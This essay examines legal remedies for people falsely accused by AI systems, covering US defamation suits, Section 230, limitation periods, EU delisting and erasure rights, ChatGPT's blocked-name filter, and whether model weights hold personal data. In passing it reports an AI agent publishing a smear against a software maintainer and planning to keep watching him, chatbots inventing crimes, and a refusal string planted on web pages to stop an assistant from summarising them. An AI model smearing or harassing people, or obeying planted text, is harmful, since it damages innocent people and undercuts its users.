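| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general had sued the company | Invented, according to the complaint | No ruling on liability reported |
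| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol | Apparently invented | Settled by October 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Invented, according to the complaint | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers were involved in scams | Confusion with other companies | Preliminary injunction in May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

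A journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it told him that Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, which the journalist soon established was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost, largely because the Georgia judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

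Former customers of Wolf River, a solar contractor, apparently believed an AI's accusation against it. According to PPC Land, Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had withdrawn after seeing claims on Google that the company had settled a government lawsuit over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. These are still allegations, but they are better evidence than anything in the Rathbun case that AI accusations can lose someone business.

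Robby Starbuck's suit against Google has gone furthest on the question of notice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) reproduces part of his complaint, which alleges nearly two years of falsehoods. He had complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, then Google's chatbot, and a Google employee tried to help him. She later told him that she had failed and had resigned. His earlier case against Meta ended before a ruling, so it offers no guidance; Claims Journal (2026) reports that he dropped it.

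Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The suit covers 22 answers, all produced after those letters. Google argued that it warns users about mistakes, that Starbuck hadn't identified who read the answers, and that he hadn't shown actual malice. Adams let the case continue because at this stage Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. The letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, and those people might have done nothing. Starbuck now has to find evidence that this happened.

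Other parts of his case are much weaker. He relies on Google's own AI for the claim that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and for an "admission" that Google had deliberately biased it against him. A chatbot that makes up crimes can also make up a statistic or a confession. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, notes that the judge called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational". The judge accepted both claims only to decide whether the case could proceed.

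It helps a target to complain in writing and list each false statement with its date. Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had any warning. A company that keeps producing an accusation after a precise complaint will find it harder to claim it didn't know.

### When the accusation has a source

Shambaugh instead feared that an assistant would accurately repeat what the agent wrote. At common law, anyone who repeats a libel is as liable for it as the original author. Adding "according to a blog" doesn't help, because the defendant has to show that the accusation is true, not just that somebody made it.

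In the United States, Section 230 largely removes this rule online, at least for information that comes entirely from someone else, so a search engine can display a defamatory extract without being liable. The protection doesn't cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In a post that Spill republished, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that Google's AI answers could therefore create liability where its ordinary search results wouldn't.

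A company has its best argument for protection when its chatbot repeats an accusation that was already published elsewhere. Daily Journal considers a possible defence that chatbots merely "remix" existing material, and argues that it should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood didn't exist before the chatbot published it. Starbuck says he can prove that. If a chatbot repeated the agent's accusation against Shambaugh, he couldn't, because the company would point to the agent's website, where the accusation had already appeared.

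The assistant's wording could decide such a case. Courts have often asked whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, a test best known from a 2008 decision about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. An assistant adds almost nothing if it quotes the agent and links to its post, and little if it paraphrases the post closely. But if it turns the agent's rhetorical question into "Shambaugh has a history of discrimination", the assistant has supplied the damaging factual claim. So an American company may be safest if its assistant repeats a smear without changing its meaning.

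Some lawyers think AI companies have no protection for what their systems write. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) takes that position in a discussion of Starbuck's case, though his case is about invented claims. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) is more cautious, saying that courts in recent AI cases seem increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 when a company asks for an early dismissal. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so the ruling on that motion doesn't settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies.

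Another decision, issued by a federal appeals court in August 2026, could make early dismissal more important. The court ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give a company immunity from being sued (the opinion is on FindLaw). Meta therefore couldn't immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss claims against it. An AI company in that position may have to pay to produce documents before it can appeal, which would give it a reason to settle.

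The Munich case is the closest so far to a relayed accusation, although Google's AI Overview didn't relay its sources accurately. When people searched for the names of two publishers together with "scam", it applied complaints about other companies to the publishers. PPC Land reports that the court saw the result as a new answer, with a structure that none of the sources had. Google argued that users could check the links, but according to the Deutsche Welle reporter Connor, the judges considered the overview "a self-contained statement". A similar answer had appeared after the publishers sent Google a formal warning.

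PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the ruling. If other courts adopt the reasoning, a German target of an accusation could argue that even an accurate summary of it is in Google's own words. But the ruling isn't final, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes it as a temporary injunction.

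None of the five cases concerns an assistant that accurately repeated a false accusation from a real page. Notice would also work differently in such a case. When a target complains about an invented crime, the company can look for a source and find none, but if Shambaugh complained about a relayed accusation, the company would find a source and a denial, and might not know which to believe. His strongest complaint would be about something the company can check, such as an answer that omits that an AI agent wrote the attack.

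### When the time to sue runs out

Limitation periods for defamation are short, at one year in California, New York and England and two years in Delaware. Under the older English rule, every sale of a copy was a new publication with its own deadline. In 1849 the Duke of Brunswick successfully sued over a 17-year-old newspaper article after sending a servant to buy a copy.

Most American states follow a single-publication rule, and England adopted a version in 2013. The limitation period starts when a publisher first releases the text to the public, and later readers don't restart it. American courts apply the rule to web pages, so the deadline for suing over the agent's post would be about 11 February 2027 in a state with a one-year limit. A substantial rewrite or publication by someone else can start a new period. An aggregator's retelling therefore has its own deadline, even if Section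 230 or another defence protects its publisher.

It is unclear how the single-publication rule applies to AI answers. A company could argue that its assistant is like a website, where the same material stays available and each visit doesn't count as a new publication. But an assistant writes a new answer for each user, often in different words, so credit reports may be a better comparison. In *Hyde v. Hibernia National Bank* (1988), a federal appeals court declined to apply the rule to credit reports because an agency sends each one separately to a customer.

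Starbuck's complaint lists 22 answers by date, including four that repeat the claim about the Capitol. Google's motion to dismiss didn't raise a time limit, so the judge had no reason to decide whether each answer was a new publication. If each answer is a new publication, an accused person could sue over this week's answer even if the page it draws on is ten years old.

If the dental technician discovers the agent's post 18 months after it appeared, in a state with a one-year limit on defamation claims, she has probably lost her claim against the supplier, because courts generally don't extend the deadline for a page that anyone could have found. The supplier can then leave the post online for as long as it likes.

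## Delisting and the right to be forgotten

A person who is too late to sue over a page may still be able to have it removed from the search results for their name. In the EU and the UK, people can ask a search engine to do this under data protection law. The one-year deadline for defamation doesn't apply, and a page's age often helps the request, because old information tends to be less relevant. If the dental technician lived in Germany, she could make her request 18 months or even ten years after the supplier's agent published its post.

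Delisting removes a page from the results of searches for a person's name but leaves the page online. Erasure is the deletion of personal data by whoever holds it, such as a website, an archive or an AI company. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from the board of EU privacy regulators, explains that a delisted page may still appear in searches for other words. A search for "matplotlib AI agent blog" could therefore lead to the Rathbun post even if Google had delisted it for "Scott Shambaugh".

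### From an auction notice to Article 17

The right to be forgotten comes from a dispute over search results about old debts. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. More than a decade later, the notices still came up when people searched Google for his name. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) that Google is responsible for the personal data it processes when it lists results for a name. Google may have to remove a link even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online.

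The court reasoned that a name search gives anyone a structured overview of a person that would otherwise be very hard to put together. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the person's rights therefore override, "as a rule", the public's interest in finding the page under that name. The public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life.

Article 17 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased on any of six grounds. The most useful against a smear are that the data is no longer necessary, that someone is processing it unlawfully, or that the person objects because of their particular situation. Article 17 also has five exceptions, and search engines most often use the one for processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information. According to the EDPB, when a person objects,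 the search engine has to delist the page unless it can show compelling grounds for keeping the link.

The CJEU refined these rules in two rulings on 24 September 2019. *GC and Others* concerned sensitive information, such as a person's religion or sex life, and information about criminal proceedings. A search engine asked to delist a page containing such information may keep the link only if it is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. If the page describes an early stage of a criminal case that later ended differently, the search engine may be allowed to keep the link, but it must then rank pages with the current legal position first. This would help someone who was acquitted, but Shambaugh has no equivalent right to have his rebuttal ranked above the attack, because the accusation of gatekeeping did not lead to criminal proceedings.

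In the other ruling, *Google v CNIL*, the court held that EU law doesn't require search engines to delist pages worldwide. France's privacy regulator had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to do so. A search engine does have to delist across the EU's member states and at least seriously discourage people there from reaching the link through a non-EU version of the site. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting after weighing the interests involved.

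A newspaper may also have to change its own archive. *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), a case before the European Court of Human Rights, concerned an accurate 1994 report of a fatal road accident that the newspaper *Le Soir* had later put online. The driver, a doctor, had served his sentence and been legally rehabilitated. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name with an X in the online version, and the human rights court accepted this by 12 votes to 5. It emphasised that press archives should normally stay intact, but found that the driver was a private person, the story had no current importance and keeping his name online was harming him. Poland's highest administrative court also applied the right to be forgotten to digital press archives in March 2025, according to Dziennik Internautów's *Prawo do bycia zapomnianym*. These rulings could eventually help someone named in a news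 story about an agent's attack, but are unlikely to do so in the first few years.

### What someone has to prove about a false page

The most relevant case for a smear is *TU, RE v Google LLC* (C-460/20, 2022). Two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model and to stop showing thumbnails of photographs from one of them. The articles suggested that the managers lived in luxury at other people's expense, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that search engine operator must de-reference information* (2022). Google refused because it didn't know whether the articles were accurate. Other publications had accused the website that published them of running negative stories and then offering to delete them for money, much as the American slander sites did.

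The CJEU set out what should happen when an applicant claims that a page is false:

1. The applicant has to show that the information is manifestly inaccurate. It is enough to show this for one part of the page, as long as that part isn't minor in relation to the whole.
2. The applicant needs only the evidence that one could reasonably expect them to find. They don't need a court judgment against the publisher.
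3. The search engine doesn't have to investigate the facts itself or hear the publisher's side.
4. If the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, the search engine has to delist the page, and the publisher's freedom of expression no longer protects the link. If not, the search engine can refuse, and the applicant can go to a regulator or a court.
5. If the search engine learns that such proceedings are under way, it has to add a warning about them to the search result.

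In its analysis *TU, RE v Google LLC*, the London law firm Carter-Ruck welcomes the warning as some protection for people who still need a court judgment. The protection may be small, since simple labels made no reliable difference in the pooled studies of repetition.

The test is hard to pass. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in May 2023 that the managers hadn't shown the articles to be manifestly inaccurate, so the links stayed. But it ordered Google to stop showing the thumbnails, which told searchers very little without the articles.

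### The Rathbun post under this test

Suppose Shambaugh lived in Germany and asked Google to delist the agent's attack from searches for his name. The table uses claims from the attack and from the agent's follow-up, Rathbun (2026).

| Claim | Evidence he could send | Is it manifestly inaccurate? |
|---|---|---|
| "No technical review. Purely based on contributor identity." | The discussion on GitHub and the project's policy | No. The evidence supports the claim but also gives a good reason for the decision |
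| He has at least seven performance improvements of his own in matplotlib | The project's public history of changes | Probably not, and a wrong count would be minor |
| The rejected code was 36% faster | New benchmarks and the developers' later view that the gain was too fragile | No, but it leaves out something important |
| He was "threatened by AI" and "protecting their ego" | His own word | Nobody can show it either way |
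| He is a prejudiced gatekeeper | The reasons for the policy | It is a value judgement |

The European Court of Human Rights has long held that people can be asked to prove facts but not value judgements, although even a value judgement needs some factual basis. The agent's insults have one, since Shambaugh did reject the code because an AI had sent it. His best chance under the C-460/20 test would be to use GitHub's records to disprove one of the agent's "hallucinated details", as he calls them, and show that the attack depends on it. Without such a detail he would probably fail, and the speculation about his insecurity would stay in search results.

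He could also object without proving anything false, and a reviewer could decide either way. Google would then have to justify keeping the link, and he could argue that the post leaves out essential context, that he is a private person who volunteers in his spare time, and that an anonymous operator disowns it. Delisting would do the public little harm, because people interested in the affair could still find the post by searching for the agent. Google could reply that the post is recent, that it concerns his conduct in a widely used project and that he made the dispute famous himself. Someone who has read his side may also reasonably want to read the original post.

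It is also unclear whose freedom of expression delisting would restrict. A program has no such right, and the operator claims not to have ordered or read the post. But readers still have a right to receive information, and a page written by a machine can be useful to them. No court seems to have considered this question for an AI agent's post.

As in a defamation claim, the technician would do better if the agent accused her of falsifying particular records, because she could send Google those records with a letter from her employer. If the agent gave no dates or patients, the accusation would be much harder to disprove, even though readers would have less reason to believe it. She could still object, and she would have a good argument as a private person with nothing newsworthy about her, but Google regards some information about professional conduct as useful to future clients.

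### How Google decides, and how often it agrees

An applicant fills in a web form with the exact addresses of the pages, the name whose search results should omit them, and the reasons. Applicants need a connection to a European country, such as residence or citizenship. Google first sorts requests automatically, and software, human reviewers or both then decide them, according to its *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*. Some reviewers work for outside companies. If Google refuses a request, the applicant can complain to their national regulator.

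Google admits that it isn't good at judging whether accusations are true. Its *Right to be forgotten overview* says that it can't call witnesses or take sworn evidence, and that it defers "significantly" to a court ruling in the applicant's favour. An applicant without a ruling should therefore quote each false sentence next to a document that contradicts it.

By 16 February 2025, the date of the latest full totals available, Google had received 1,728,375 requests to delist 6,809,234 web addresses, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had delisted 51.3% of the 5.9 million addresses it had decided on. Private individuals made about nine in ten of the requests received since 2016.

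Google has become more willing to delist. *Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten* reports that Google delisted 45% of the approximately 3.2 million addresses it was asked to remove between May 2014 and May 2019. Comparing that total with the later one suggests that Google has delisted roughly 60% since then, but the two counts may treat unfinished requests differently. Demand has risen too. TVN24's *Polacy "chcą znikać z sieci"* reports 246,600 requests across Europe from January to mid-October, apparently in 2025, while Google's weekly totals imply about 177,000 for all of 2024.

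These figures include requests about old addresses, spent convictions, dead links and press coverage that politicians dislike, so they don't show how often requests to remove false accusations succeed. Poland offers a slightly closer comparison. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that most Polish requests in 2025 concerned false content and that Google approved about half of all requests. But Google doesn't publish detailed reasons for its refusals by country, so the approval rate for requests about false content may have been higher or lower.

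The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says in *Google must take down search results with manifestly inaccurate personal data* that delisting there can be much quicker and cheaper than a defamation claim against the website. The request form is free and doesn't require the name of the agent's operator. A delisting request may therefore be the most practical first step for a European attacked by an anonymous agent.

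### What Americans can do

Shambaugh has no such right in the United States. *Remember the Right to Be Forgotten*, a 2018 note by the law firm Manatt, reports that attempts to introduce one had failed, and there still seems to be no general federal version. American courts have also treated search results as speech that the First Amendment protects, so a law like Article 17 would face a constitutional challenge.

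Google voluntarily removes some results, including intimate images published without consent, certain personal details such as home addresses and bank account numbers, and pages on sites that charge to take content down. An ordinary false or insulting post fits none of these categories. If the post also included the target's home address, the target could request removal under the personal details policy, and the accusation would disappear from some results along with the address.

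For defamation, Google generally expects a court ruling against the author, and even then it may have no legal duty to remove the page from its results. This process is little help to someone who can't identify the AI agent's operator. The requirement also invites fraud. Eugene Volokh has documented forged court orders that people sent to Google to get pages removed.

An American who is also a citizen of an EU country could use the European form to request delisting. The delisting would apply in Europe, so it would not help much with a job search in the United States.

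India has a different arrangement, in which government bodies and courts play a large part. Google received 4,006 removal requests from the Indian government in the first half of 2026, up 61%, and defamation was the leading reason, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026). These requests cover all of Google's services, most often YouTube, so they aren't comparable with Europe's numbers. A judge can examine evidence that Google's reviewers can't, but officials can also use removal requests against their critics. The total doesn't show how many requests protected private people.

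### Whether a delisted page can reach an AI answer

A delisting applies to one address, one name and one search engine. Suppose Google delists an agent's post for a woman in Germany.

| Where somebody looks for her | What happens to the page |
|---|---|
| Google in Germany, searching for her name | Google hides it |
| Google in the United States, searching for her name | It can still appear |
| Google anywhere, searching for other words on the page | It can still appear |
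| Bing or Yahoo | She has to make a separate request |
| An archived capture or a rewritten copy | Each address needs its own request |
| Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode | Google's guidance doesn't specify |
| Google's Gemini app | Google's guidance doesn't specify |
| ChatGPT with web search | She can make a separate request to OpenAI; whether Google's decision has any effect is undocumented |

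According to Google's guidance, its delisting process covers "search properties, like Google Search, Image Search, Video Search, and Google News". AI Overviews appear inside Google Search, so the guidance most naturally means that a page delisted for a name shouldn't be used in an overview for that name. Gemini is a separate product, so there is less reason to think that delisting extends to it. No published company document or regulator's decision seems to settle either question.

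The closest technical evidence concerns pages removed from Google's ordinary results for every query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) collected cases in which such pages still appeared in AI Overviews. Site owners had blocked some of the pages, and Google had penalised others. In the cases that Search Engine Roundtable followed up, the pages disappeared from the overviews within about a day, which suggests that AI Overviews follow removals from search after a delay. They may not follow delisting in the same way, because a page that Google has delisted for a name stays in the index.

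That could be a problem for any assistant that writes its own queries. A recruiter might ask about Shambaugh by name, and the assistant might search for "matplotlib maintainer AI agent dispute". A filter that looks for his name in the query would not catch this search. The assistant could then open the post, find his name in the title and use the post to answer the recruiter. Google may also apply the filter to the user's question, but it hasn't published how this works.

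Anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, according to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. The form asks for links to the conversations, detailed reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI advises people to include the web addresses cited in those conversations, so the procedure seems to cover retrieved pages as well as what the model learned in training. Like Google, OpenAI can't investigate disputed facts but considers court decisions. It gives no approval rate and warns that a successful request doesn't affect search engines.

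It isn't known whether a page delisted by a search engine can still reach ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists "search and shopping providers" among the companies OpenAI shares data with, so at least some of ChatGPT's search results may come from another company's index. ChatGPT might never receive the accusation if the provider removes pages delisted for a name before sending its results, but it will if the provider sends them unfiltered.

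There is a good legal argument that the right should cover AI answers. The CJEU worried in 2014 that a list of links gives a structured overview of a person, and an assistant's summary does this more completely. The thumbnail ruling also supports the argument. *An accurate thumbnail of European data protection and search engine indexing* recounts that the court's adviser, the Advocate General, thought a search engine showing thumbnails "appears to act not only as an intermediary but rather as a content creator". The court largely followed his analysis of thumbnails. An assistant that puts a sentence from a post into a paragraph about someone changes the sentence's context much more than a thumbnail does. But the CJEU has yet to rule on whether delisting applies to AI answers, and the Munich ruling against Google is about false statements in the AI overview itself.

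SiliconANGLE's *UK orders Google to provide AI Overviews opt-out option for publishers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let website owners keep their content out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary results. Like the older robots.txt, this control belongs to website owners and doesn't help the person named in an accusation.

### Objections to delisting

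Critics call delisting a form of censorship because a page that nobody can find under the relevant name loses most of its readers, even though it stays online. This objection is serious when a politician wants to hide a scandal, and the law makes an exception for such cases. In one of Google's published examples, a Bulgarian politician asked it to delist 11 pages about allegedly illegal professional conduct, and Google refused because of his current public role. The objection is weaker for a private person, because employers never had a right to find every insult about an applicant in a few seconds, and anyone who searches for the dispute can still find the insult.

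Others object to a private company deciding what people can find. Google isn't a neutral judge, it uses software to decide some cases, and the author of the page usually has no say before the decision. Google notifies website owners where possible, and they can ask it to reconsider. Regulators and courts can also overrule it. But these safeguards mostly work for people who know about them and have the patience to use them. Even so, it is hard to think of a better first stage, because few court systems could take on 1.7 million extra disputes.

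People can also use the right to hide true accusations. The managers in C-460/20 wanted to remove criticism of an investment business that future investors might have wanted to read. In Google's figures, about 1% of requesters, possibly including reputation firms, accounted for around 20% of the addresses. AI agents make this problem worse because their reports can look unreliable even when they are true. If an agent correctly reported that a technician falsifies records, she could point to its anonymous operator and lack of sources, and a hurried reviewer might believe her. The requirement of manifest inaccuracy helps to prevent this, because a bad source isn't proof that a claim is false, but it also means that innocent people sometimes can't prove their case.

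A delisting request can also draw new attention to what someone wants to hide. Costeja González is now famous for the debts he wanted people to forget. In 2015, British newspapers wrote about pages that Google had delisted, and those articles then appeared in searches for the complainant's name. The UK's privacy regulator gave Google 35 days to delist the articles too, according to The Verge Today's *Google right forgotten request stories must be removed*. The regulator accepted that newspapers would want to cover such removals and that people should be able to find the articles, but not by searching for the complainant's name.

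Google has since reduced this risk by no longer giving website owners personal data about the requester. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* links the change to a Swedish court case. The EDPB also advises that search engines generally don't need to contact the source website. Still, the operator of a site with only a few posts could probably guess who had complained. An agent that manages its own site might also guess, and write another post about the complaint. Rathbun's "next steps" include monitoring whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and documenting "future incidents". Shambaugh would have to ask Google to delist any new post separately, because it would have a new address.

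## Correcting or erasing an accusation in an AI system

Even if every search engine delists a smear, an AI assistant can still repeat it. The assistant may find the page with a query that leaves out the target's name, or its model may have learned the accusation in training. Fixing one of these problems usually doesn't fix the other.

### Five measures

An accused person can hope for five kinds of remedy, including output filters and unlearning. An output filter blocks or changes an assistant's answer without changing the model's weights. Unlearning techniques are meant to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from the start.

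| Measure | Who carries it out | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding a page from retrieval | The site's owner, a search provider or the AI company | Answers that depend on that address | Copies at other addresses; the weights |
| Output filter | The AI company | Any answer in the filtered product that contains the blocked name or claim | The weights; products without the filter |
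| Unlearning | The model's developer | What one model has learned | Other models; pages an assistant can still fetch |
| Retraining on cleaned data | The model's developer | The new model | Models already released; pages an assistant can still fetch |
| Publishing a rebuttal | The target | Assistants that find and open it; later models that train on it | The accusation itself |

For most private people, the first measure fits best. A model is unlikely to learn an accusation against the dental technician from a single post, so an assistant that repeats it has probably fetched the page. The AI company can stop its assistant from using that address without altering the model or blocking anything else online about her. But she can't make this change herself, and the supplier's agent can publish the same text at a new address the next day.

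If the product allows it, she can switch off web search and ask again several times in new conversations to get some idea of where an answer comes from. If the accusation appears only with search on, it probably comes from a web page. If it also appears with search off, the model has either learned it or made it up. A made-up story is more likely to change from one answer to the next.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

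In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write the name David Mayer. An Ars Technica report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, attributed the error to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it. The database's *Incident 855* lists six names that triggered the error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza.

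At least two of these men had good reason to complain. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. It had also accused Turley, an American law professor, of involvement in a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. Hood settled with OpenAI out of court (Willison, 2024). Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report and later lost his job over the invented Shambaugh quotations, commented under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. He dated the filter to April 2023, after Hood's settlement. The article had called this explanation speculation.

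A filter like this works whether the model learned the claim, invented it or found it on a page. ChatGPT's filter was also hard to get round. TechSpot reports that entering a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it didn't work.

But the filter blocked true statements along with false ones. A student couldn't ask ChatGPT about Zittrain's writing on internet law, and another man named Brian Hood couldn't get help with a letter containing his own name. According to the AI Incident Database, attackers might also exploit the filter. Putting a blocked name on a web page could perhaps stop ChatGPT from summarising it, much as the refusal string on the agent's GitHub pages apparently stopped Claude.

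Willison points out that the filter affected only the consumer apps, not the API through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. A recruitment tool built on the same model could still have called Hood a criminal.

OpenAI soon let ChatGPT write "David Mayer" again, while the other names stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Users had guessed that a GDPR request had caused the block. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

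A filter on Shambaugh's name would help him little. ChatGPT would stop partway through any answer about matplotlib that mentioned him, and an employer couldn't learn from it that a bot had written the attack. An employer who gets an error message for only one applicant may also wonder why. A narrower filter could block just the accusation, but it would have to recognise the accusation in any wording, and a filter loose enough to do that might also block his denial.

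### A murder that never happened

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that test whether European law can force a better correction. The first, from April 2024, was about a wrong date of birth. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI answered that it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

The second complaint concerned a far worse error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Euronews (2025) reports that ChatGPT correctly gave his hometown and the number and gender of his children. The Decoder points out that nobody has established where it got those details. The correct details probably made the story more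 believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

noyb (2025) filed the complaint with Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025, relying on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. Dawn reports that the group wanted the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model. OpenAI told journalists that it was still reviewing the case.

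Neither complaint seems to have led to a published decision. Austria's regulator passed the date-of-birth complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European office, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025. In the spring of 2023, regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT. Poland's followed a complaint about invented biographical details. But no regulator appears to have ordered OpenAI to remove a false claim about a person from a model's weights.

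ChatGPT stopped producing the murder story anyway. Heise online reports that noyb attributes this to ChatGPT having begun to search the web for current information. The same model might still produce the story with search switched off.

Web search helped Holmen because the accusation against him was invented and no page supported it. But the accusation against the dental technician is on the supplier's website, so a search would lead ChatGPT to it.

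### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

The GDPR's right to erasure covers only personal data. If a model's weights contain such data, a company may have to change the model. If they don't, the company may only have to change what its assistant writes.

Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) took the second view in July 2024. The argument in Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) has four steps:

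1. Before training, software splits text into fragments called tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the same fragments turn up in unrelated words.
2. Training turns the relationships between tokens into numbers. The model doesn't keep the original text, and no key exists that would restore all of it.
3. The EU's Court of Justice has treated such things as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or their property. Tokens and the numbers relating them don't.
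4. Researchers can sometimes extract training data from a model, but this takes expertise, money and access to the original data, and it may be illegal in Germany. The court counts only lawful ways of identifying someone that don't require disproportionate effort.

The Hamburg DPA still gives people rights over a chatbot's input and output. In its example, someone who types their own name into an organization's chatbot and gets false information can demand to see the data about them in both, to have it corrected and, where the law allows, to have it erased. Denmark's regulator took a similar view of models in 2023, comparing them to statistical reports that contain only aggregated data.

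The EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, disagreed that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model wasn't designed to provide it. A regulator should treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data, directly or by asking the model questions, is insignificant. The board says such data can include inaccurate information that a model has statistically inferred, which could cover a case like Holmen's.

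The first step of Hamburg's argument is weak. A printed book also consists of letters that appear in every other book, and it can still contain facts about someone. Whether anyone can retrieve those facts matters more. A model will give a famous politician's correct date of birth to any user who asks, without an attack or access to training data. Hamburg's conclusion is more plausible for people like the technician, about whom a model has probably learned nothing.

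The EDPB's test fits this difference better but is harder to apply, because a regulator has to examine each model. Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the opinion and 161 of "may" or "might", and he expects regulators to diverge. German regulators had already diverged. Baden-Wuerttemberg's regulator thinks numerically coded data can identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), says language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

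The court rulings that come closest to deciding whether an AI model contains personal data are in copyright cases. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models output them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy", because it didn't store the pictures it was trained on. Neither ruling settles the question for personal data, because copyright and data protection law use different tests, but the Munich court's reasoning would help a person if a model reproduces an accusation against them when prompted.

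If the EDPB is right, a regulator can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data from a dataset or, where that isn't possible, to erase the whole dataset or even the model. Any such order has to be proportionate, and one blog post would hardly justify deleting a model that millions of people use. The opinion lists output filters and unlearning among the measures a company might take voluntarily. In practice, a target may therefore get much the same remedy under either view, unless people can download the model and run it without the company's filters.

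### The EU's proposed changes

The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 24 November.

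The member states would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, so the dispute over weights would continue. They would add an article on data in which a code replaces a person's name. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that such data can be personal for one organization but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. An AI company might argue that it can't identify anyone from its model's weights, though that would be difficult if the model answers questions about people by name.

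Another new article in the draft, 88bis, covers the use of personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) because, on its reading of the draft, companies could generally assume that their interest in using the data outweighs people's rights. The draft also refers to the existing right to object, but noyb says this right would apply anyway. If noyb is right, an accused person would find it harder to claim that training an AI on the attack was unlawful from the start, and would have to object after finding out about it.

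The member states also want to let organizations treat some requests as excessive. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many nearly identical requests solely to cause harm. The target of an accusation often has to send nearly identical requests too, because each copy has its own address, but their purpose is not to cause harm.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI has the most detailed procedure, a removal form that asks for links to conversations and the pages they cite. Its privacy policy has also let people request corrections since 2023, but OpenAI warns there that its models may be too complex to correct. In that case, it offers to consider removing the information from ChatGPT's output, which sounds more like filtering than unlearning.

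In its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic promises a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in Claude's answers, but adds that this may not be technically feasible. Under Google's privacy guide for Gemini, people can ask for corrections where the law gives them that right. Meta has a form for people whose information appears in its AI's answers, and has asked applicants to submit a prompt and the answer it produced as evidence.

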